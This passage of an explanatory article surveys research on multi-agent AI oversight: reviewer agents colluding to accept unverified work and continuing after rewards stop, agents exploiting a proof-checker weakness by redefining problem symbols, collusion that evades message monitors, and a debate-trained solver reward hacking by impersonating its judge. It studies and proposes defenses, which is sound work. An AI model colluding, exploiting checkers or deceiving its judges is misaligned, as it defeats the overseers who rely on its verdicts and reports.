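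When one agent was replaced and the reward had stopped, the new agent always rejected, so the pair no longer accepted together. But the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. This differs from the repeated game's prediction that a new partner ends the agreement because the threat of future punishment disappears. Cahyono's explanation is that the agent that stayed had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, a belief that doesn't depend on who its partner is.

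When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept as well. Within five rounds, collusion formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs when Cahyono replaced one agent, compared with 2 of 15 when both were replaced. For Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs with one new agent and 4 of 15 with two. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded again either way. Using a different company's model as the replacement didn't prevent this, and collusion formed again in 69 of 90 of those runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new and came from the same two models.

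Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion in every pair if the reward had also stopped. Deleting only part of the memory was less reliable. Deleting the record of past messages stopped GPT-6 Luna from colluding completely, but Gemini still colluded in 45% of rounds and DeepSeek in 100%. Deleting the agents' private reflections made little difference for any of the three models.

In a small follow-up with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, Cahyono stopped the reward and varied how many past rounds the agents could remember. Pairs that remembered two rounds stopped colluding immediately. Pairs that remembered five colluded in 24% of the next five rounds and in none of the five after that, when they no longer remembered any rewarded rounds. Pairs with full memory were still colluding in 72% of rounds.

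Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective change. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs and, at the same time, made Bob's work faulty for three rounds. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases each with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, and in 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents whose memory he had wiped never accepted it.

These results come from one kind of task and from pairs that colluded within ten rounds, so they may overstate how persistent collusion usually is. Cahyono repeated most of the tests with GPT-6 Luna on database searches. Five pairs kept colluding after the reward ended without notice, much as in the original tests, but when told it had ended, they colluded in only 1 of 25 rounds. A designer can first try telling the agents that the reward has ended, as long as someone checks whether this has worked.

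### Collusion or a reasonable workaround

On a milder reading of these experiments, the agents relaxed a rule they could not follow, and breaking it usually did no harm. Most of the work they accepted was correct, and a summary of the tests is still evidence, though weaker than the full log. Human reviewers who could never obtain a required document might well do the same.

Several results support this reading. Collusion ended once the rule became workable. According to Rzeczpospolita, when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents for accepting work regardless of its quality, collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. This suggests that those agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way to reach accurate verdicts.

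Cahyono also checked whether colluding GPT-6 Luna agents would break other rules. An auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and said that its partner would lose 10 points if it answered "no". In 60 answers, no agent lied to protect its partner, although the same agents had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work without the log. In another experiment, Bob admitted that two of his tests had failed and asked Alice to return a favor by accepting his work anyway. Alice accepted the incorrect work in only 2 of 27 cases. When Cahyono introduced a new rule that the agents could follow, they followed it.

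Even on the milder reading, the behavior can do harm. The agents were told to earn rewards while complying with the rule, and they could always reject the work. Anyone relying on the system would assume "accepted" meant that a reviewer had seen the full log. If one piece of work in ten is faulty and the reviewers accept everything, a tenth of the approved work is faulty. The experiments don't show how many hidden faults colluding reviewers would miss when they see only summaries, because in the tests with faulty work the agents had either the complete log or an open admission of failure.

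Agents that keep accepting after the reward has stopped are harder to excuse, since they no longer gain anything by accepting. Cahyono treats the start of collusion as an adaptation to the rule, and its persistence after the reward ends as the problem.

### Agents that reported cheating

Agents don't always go along with each other's rule-breaking. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could send private messages, post on a public board and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions were not to cheat.

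The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the system that checked submissions. The agent could redefine the symbols in a problem to turn a hard statement into a trivial one, then prove that instead. Other agents learned the trick from private messages and from the library, which published every accepted proof. Within about 27 minutes, the agents had used it on all 34 remaining problems.

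About 9% of the agents exploited the weakness, and another 5% began honestly but later exploited it too. About 24% reported or protested against the cheating, and the remaining 62% never noticed it. One agent discovered the trick after losing a difficult problem to it. It warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another tested the weakness before raising it on the public board. Several proposed a sound fix, which was to compare the statement a proof established with the one the problem required.

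The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the study as a case study rather than a benchmark, so these percentages don't predict how often agents elsewhere would cheat or report cheating. The agents' behavior is also not a clear case of collusion, since they competed for the problems and made no general agreement to hide the trick.

The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an honest agent could lose the problem to a cheat while still working on a real proof. This competition seems to have given some agents a reason to copy the trick and others a reason to inspect their rivals' proofs. The reviewers in the experiment by Shi and colleagues shared their reward and had no such reason.

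Reporting also failed to stop the cheating. As Kumari explains, the agents could not remove false proofs, reopen problems or penalize anyone, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. A designer who relies on agents to expose each other has to give someone the power to act on their reports.

### Detecting collusion from results

Messages are an obvious place to look for collusion, but agents can plan to collude without doing it, or do it without writing anything suspicious. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore measured both what agents wrote and what they did. Their agents had to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving hospital patients. These tasks have a known score for every possible outcome, which makes it possible to calculate regret:

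regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Here F is the score that the designer wants the whole group to maximize, x is the actual outcome, and x* is the best outcome, or the usual outcome when nobody colludes. High regret alone could mean that the agents were merely incompetent. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculated each agent's own regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. They defined the coalition's advantage as

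average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

In an invented example, a group of agents usually scores 100 points but scores 92 when two of them have a private channel, so the regret is 8. Each of the two could have gained 1 more point by acting differently, and each of the others could have gained 5. The advantage is the difference, 4 points, which suggests that the pair did well while everyone else lost out.

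Careful collusion may not show up in the group's overall score. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favor themselves without lowering the group's total. If the alliance included the agent that controlled shared supplies, it usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed as low as normal. Designers should therefore compare results between agents and pay most attention to those that control something the others need.

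In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. They tested 19 models and used another model to rate the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| | Models in which the pair's advantage rose | Models in which the message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction to favor the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

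Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting. The first row is weak support for this, because even a small increase in advantage counted. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more models would show an increase about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the extra channel may also have helped the pair just by letting them communicate more. The second row is much stronger support, because chance would produce 15 or more increases less than 1% of the time.

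Even among agents instructed to collude, the message ratings did not predict the advantage, and the correlation across the 19 models was slightly negative (−0.14). Some agents discussed a plan in detail and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents and could miss others that colluded quietly.

The regret measure requires a known score and a suspected group of colluders. Code review has no such score for each outcome, but a designer can create one by planting faults. Suppose that reviewers who cannot communicate miss 20 of 100 planted faults, while a pair that reviews each other's work misses 45. The extra 25 measure how much worse the arrangement performs, whatever the cause. The designer can better test whether the reviewers were colluding for a reward by comparing new pairs that receive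 the reward with new pairs that never do. Withdrawing the reward from the original pair and counting again could mislead, because Cahyono's results show that agents that learned to collude for a reward may continue without it.

Both sides of a debate can also perform poorly for reasons other than collusion. Brown, Kirch and colleagues told debaters to underperform on certain questions and found that training corrected them more slowly on those questions. They ruled out agreement between the debaters as the cause of the slower correction.

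### Testing whether two agents act as one

A designer can also test whether two agents respond to changes as if they were a single agent with one goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalizes this test. It defines a group as a collective agent if modeling the group as one rational agent correctly predicts both its ordinary behavior and its behavior after someone changes the conditions.

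Their main example is actor-critic, a standard machine learning method. The actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward of each action. Neither aims directly at the true reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version, the two together behave like one agent that does. Studying each part's goal separately can therefore give the wrong idea of what the system will do. Finding a collective agent is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong, since in this case the designer wants the two parts to act as one.

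They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. When the median vote decided, treating each country as one agent predicted how the outcome changed with citizens' preferences with 89% less error than a simple baseline. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. Whether a group acts as one agent can therefore depend on the rules for combining its members' choices.

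The designer of a review system could change the rewards so that agents would behave differently if they were colluding than if they were acting independently. Suppose that Alice earns 2 extra points for each real fault she reports in Bob's work, while Bob loses 3. If Alice cares only about her own reward, she should report more faults. If the two act as one agent, she should report fewer, because each report now costs the pair a point. The designer would need to plant faults in Bob's work to be sure that Alice had something to find. Jørgensen and colleagues tested their method only in theory and simulation, so the result would not by itself prove collusion.

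### Removing the reasons to collude

The simplest remedy is to check, before the agents start, that they can follow every rule and still earn a good reward. In the review experiments, an agent could send only 200 characters but needed thousands. A designer can avoid this by storing the log where the reviewer can read it directly, which also stops the author from choosing what to show. If the evidence might still be missing, the reviewer needs a third verdict, such as "could not verify", that sends the work to someone else. The system should leave those cases out of the reviewer's score so that a reviewer doesn't lose points for correctly giving that verdict, as the obedient agents did for following the rules.

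Rewards should also give each reviewer something to gain from finding its partner's faults. In the scheme by Shi and colleagues, both verdicts affected both agents' rewards. If Alice's verdict affected only her own reward, she would no longer share Bob's interest in having his work accepted. She would still gain by accepting most work unseen as long as most of it was good, so the designer would also have to plant enough faults to make her lose by doing so. If the penalty for accepting bad work equals the reward for accepting good work, an agent that accepts everything breaks even when half of the work is faulty. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it breaks even when a tenth of the work is faulty.

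Training can also reduce collusion. *PROVE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach agents in the same environment to base their verdicts on evidence they had verified. Fewer than 200 training interactions reduced an open 27-billion-parameter model's collusion rate on new task sequences from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents kept their full memory and did their own tasks about as well as before. They still received feedback that rewarded accepting without the log, but no longer based their verdicts on it. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have a low collusion rate, so anyone using this training should check that the reviewer accepts sound work once the log arrives.

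Letting agents report each other can work only if reports have consequences, but poorly designed consequences can encourage false reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing agents that can report a rival for breaking a rule. The paper begins with a simple mechanism that removes every reported agent, then explores more robust ones. A removed agent earns nothing from then on. Under the simple mechanism, an agent could gain by falsely reporting an honest rival, since the rival's share would become available. The designer can reduce this incentive by having an outside test confirm each report before removing anyone, and by penalizing false reports.

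Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced collusion that involves private messages or false claims. They also recommend tighter access controls for agents that control shared resources.

If agents in a running system have already begun to collude, the designer should first repair the faulty rule or reward. If the reward stays faulty, replacing one agent means the other can teach the newcomer to collude, and wiping both agents' memories only restarts the process. The DeepSeek pairs colluded in 79% of the rounds after their memories were wiped. After the repair, the designer should test the existing agents with planted faults. If they still approve work without checking it, the designer should save a copy of both agents' complete histories for whoever investigates, then clear them. Clearing the histories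 also deletes anything useful the agents had learned about the task, which is a reason to try the repair alone first.

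## Testing whether opposing agents beat simpler arrangements

Opposing agents use several times as much computation as a single model, so a finished system has to beat a simpler one that uses less. If people will rely on the judge's verdicts, the designer should measure how often those verdicts are right. If debate is only a way to train a model that will later answer alone, the accuracy of that model's answers matters more. Training can improve the answers while making the verdicts worse, so a test should record both.

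The test questions need known answers and should resemble the real work. They should also include many that the strong agents get wrong, to test whether the judge can reject wrong answers.

### Four arrangements to beat

| Comparison | Explanation for a good result that it rules out |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | The judge already knew the answer or could work it out |
| Consultancy | Any explanation from a stronger model would have helped, even with nobody opposing it |
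| One strong model | The judge only passed on what the best agent would have answered by itself |
| Self-consistency at the same cost | The extra computation produced the gain |

A judge working alone can either answer the question from scratch or assess an answer that an agent proposes. Assessing a proposed answer is the fairer comparison for an author-critic system, because the judge does the same job with only the critic missing.

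Comparing the system with one strong model sets a minimum for its performance, even when the designer doesn't trust that model. Qwen3.5-122B, the author in the tree case, solved 73.7% of the programming problems by itself. A judge that accepted all its programs without reading them would be right about as often. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for recognizing correct answers and the F1 score for recognizing incorrect ones. The judge that accepts everything gets about 0.85 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.42.

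### Matching the cost

Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question. In a debate, two agents each write a 1,000-token answer and two 500-token replies, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 5,000. One model could write five separate answers with that many tokens. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake in all five answers, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. The designer has to run the vote to find out which figure is closer.

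It is better to match arrangements on total price than on output tokens alone. Agents reread the growing transcript before every speech, providers charge for input as well as output, and strong models cost more per token than weak ones. If the designer doesn't trust the strong model's votes, the money can instead pay for a second consultant or more verdicts from the judge.

On tasks with known answers, debate between peers often fails to beat simpler arrangements. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat a well-prompted single model or repeated sampling. In other work it reviews, which compared methods at equal budgets, debate or aggregation won at some budgets and self-consistency won at others.

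*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why debate may not beat self-consistency. If reading a critique leaves an agent's average chance of being right unchanged, debate can gain accuracy only through the final vote, which self-consistency also provides. If critiques help, the improvement grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less useful, so accuracy can peak after a few rounds and then fall.

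Agents may also argue without changing their answers. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. Across the groups, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent chose the same option at the end as at the start. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment did not test whether debate improves accuracy. It does show that heated disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that any agent reconsidered. When final answers barely differ from first answers, a vote after the debate will give nearly the same result as a vote before it.

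### When the debaters know more than the judge

The best-known favorable result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which debaters had read a story and the judge had not. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after hearing the most persuasive debaters, compared with 54% without a debate. Quanta describes these debaters as trained, but their weights did not change. According to the research group Arcadia Alignment in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the researchers instead used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N versions of a speech and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

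Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the 54% leaves much room for improvement. The 22-point gain shows that debaters can draw evidence from a text and that a judge can use it, but not that debate would help a judge who had also read the story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. As Qian explains, debate also clearly beat the judge alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the article, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Quanta's summary that debate "always led to more accuracy" is therefore too strong if the comparison is with the judge alone.

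Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges who already held views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical. The judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The GPT-4o debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer, questioned the AI over three rounds, and answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

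| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy, a statistically significant lead. Most of it comes from the mainstream judges, who often abandoned a right answer when a consultant argued against it. They switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptical judges could be due to chance.

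People's confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25.

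The size of debate's lead depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. The published breakdown implies that people ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If a consultant is right in a share q of cases, people should be right in a share

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

Consultancy matches debate's 70.1% when q, the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, is about 0.70. The consultants in the experiment took sides at random and were right in 49% of sessions. If people responded the same way to a consultant that argued for its own conclusion, consultancy would beat debate whenever that consultant was right more than 70% of the time. A designer who can't tell how often the consultant is right, or whether it is honest, has more reason to choose debate. Comparisons of the two should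 report results for both an assigned consultant and one that chooses its own answer.

### When the judge can see the same evidence

Code review is usually a different problem, because the judge can read the whole program and only has trouble assessing it. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako let debaters produce their own answers to such tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge the answers without any arguments worked at least as well as either. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and debate made this worse.

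The same two researchers and a colleague later got better results from the author-critic format, where a critic can reject an answer without supplying another. In the three pairings of models where a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher than with consultancy. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same.

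One of those gains depended partly on a weak baseline. With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy improved and debate's lead on the programming problems shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The designer should therefore put as much effort into prompts for the simpler arrangements as into those for the debate, and tune all of them on questions that are not in the final test.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether extra computation explained debate's gain on programming problems. In the pairing where debate had succeeded, adding a second consultant did not close the gap. A second consultant provides another defense of an answer but does not independently check the first defense. They did not run this control on the visual puzzles where the other two pairings succeeded, so extra computation might still explain part of those gains.

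Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their final accuracy was modest despite the large rise.

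The information gap in this experiment was large even though no debater had a document that the judge lacked, because Claude Opus 4.5 had absorbed far more about these subjects than the non-experts who judged it. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, this result does not support the claim in the paper's summary that the benefit carries over.

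Model judges had less room to improve, and their results were mixed. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two models started at almost the same accuracy, so a judge's initial accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether debate would help.

### When training rewards debaters for winning

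In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. According to a co-author's talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only arrangement tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. The debaters knew the story being debated, and the judge did not.

The talk also describes a flaw in an earlier comparison, where the judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time and the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the judge is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of cases, a baseline that almost any debate would beat. The 2024 study trained a better-calibrated judge to avoid this problem, and debate still had an advantage.

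In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate training without hidden evidence. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, and the solver earned reward for convincing the judge. In debate, a second copy of the trained model criticized the solution first. The judge then voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward according to their shares of the votes.

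The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily while the solver's reward rose and its accuracy eventually declined. The solver had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

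With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak. A team without an answer key can't tell when the baseline has peaked, so it may keep training until the model gets worse.

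Win rates during self-play cannot measure a debater's improvement, because its opponent improves too. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each saved version of the solver and critic against slightly older and newer opponents. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about 40%. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same over that period, whereas training raised it in the 2024 study, where the debaters had more evidence to offer.

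Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may also have cut useful explanations. The standard prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and by late in training the critic rarely conceded anything. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work on easier problems in which the solver's answers improved while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the judge's verdicts, though not for someone who wants only the solver.

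Part of the debate result could reflect how much training debate needed, since it took more steps to reach its peak and only half of each batch trained the solver. The accuracy comparison pools four debate runs and three baseline runs, and Kenton and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at the same problem make their statistics look more certain than they are. The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is therefore less certain than the difference in how well the judge resisted exploitation.

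### Selecting the best speech instead of training

A full training run is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate some of its effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every combination. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom among N answers, drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best picks that answer with probability

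(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

If 50 answers are equally likely, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of being selected with a single draw and an 18% chance with ten. Drawing more answers favors high-scoring ones more strongly, much as further training would.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. By contrast, in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that training the critic mattered.

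The two findings may be compatible. Selection works separately on each question, so a solver can't learn from it a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns such a trick. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the debaters could not reason privately before writing, so the critic listed several false flaws before finding a real one.

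Arcadia also compared debate with letting the solver think for as many tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles. On mathematical proofs in Lean, the extra thinking worked better than debate, and adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy. The comparison leaves out selection, which took about 52,500 model calls and 500 dollars per question.

### Why the studies disagree

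Differences in what the agents know explain a good part of the disagreement. Debate can help by delivering evidence that only the debaters have, but if the judge already has the same evidence, it helps only when the critic notices something the judge would have missed. A designer can measure the first effect by running the same debates with and without the source documents available to the judge.

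A weak judge has more to gain from debate but may be less able to use it. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. A critic then helped the judge, and a rebuttal from the solver helped further, though the rebuttal had not helped the stronger judge. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, however, gpt-oss-20b was one of the judges that gained nothing from debate. It checked the work for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate.

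These two results also differ in whether anyone trained the debaters. Rebuttals made no difference with prompted models but helped a weak judge during training, when the solver was learning to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that follows a harmful prompt is easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

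The result also depends on the task, as the Lean proofs show. A favorable result on one kind of work is a reason to run a test on another kind, but it can't replace that test.

### How many questions a test needs

Many of these comparisons are too small to detect the differences that would matter to a designer. When two arrangements answer separate sets of questions, each needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

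questions, where p is the expected accuracy and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. To detect a rise of 5 points from about 70%, the designer needs 16 × 0.21 / 0.0025 = 1,344 questions for each arrangement. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The test needs fewer questions if both arrangements answer the same ones, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If D is the share of such questions and d is the difference in accuracy, the test needs about 8D / d² questions. For example, if only the debate is right on 10% of questions and only the simpler arrangement is right on 5%, then D is 0.15, d is 0.05, and about 480 questions are enough. A small pilot can estimate D.

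The first formula also helps in interpreting published results. Rahman and colleagues had about 220 sessions of each kind with skeptical judges, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. They found no significant difference in those sessions, which is weak evidence that debate doesn't help skeptics more than consultancy does. The five human experiments by Carro and colleagues averaged about 100 people each, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points between separate groups.

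Fifty debates on each of 28 questions give a precise result for those 28 but only a rough guide to others, so repeating debates is no substitute for adding questions. The same problem arises when one person judges many debates, so the analysis should group results by judge as well as by question.

A designer should also choose the main comparison before seeing any results. Someone who tests a system against four alternatives and reports whichever one it beats has four chances to get a win by luck. Requiring the system to beat all four avoids this. With 200 separate questions per arrangement and accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so finding no difference would not rule out a useful gain or a serious loss.

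### What to log

Unlike overall accuracy, the records below can show why a system failed. A designer should start keeping them before the first test, since most are impossible to reconstruct afterward.

| What to log | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each agent's private answer before and after the exchange | Conformity, if right answers turn wrong more often than when agents reconsider alone |
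| The cases an agent makes for both sides, with each checkable claim marked true or false | Performative argument |
| The judge's verdict before the debate, after the opening speeches and at the end | Speeches that add nothing or mislead a judge who was right |
| Every claim the judge checked, and the result | A judge that repeats the critic instead of checking |
| The length, formatting and order of winning and losing speeches | Judge exploitation through style |
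| Win rates against older opponents, with the judge's accuracy on known answers | Judge exploitation learned in training, if win rates rise and accuracy does not |
| Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, counted separately | A judge that accepts or rejects nearly everything |
| Planted faults that reviewers miss, with and without a shared reward | Collusion |
| The tokens and money that every agent and judge uses | A gain that the same spending on a simpler arrangement would also produce |
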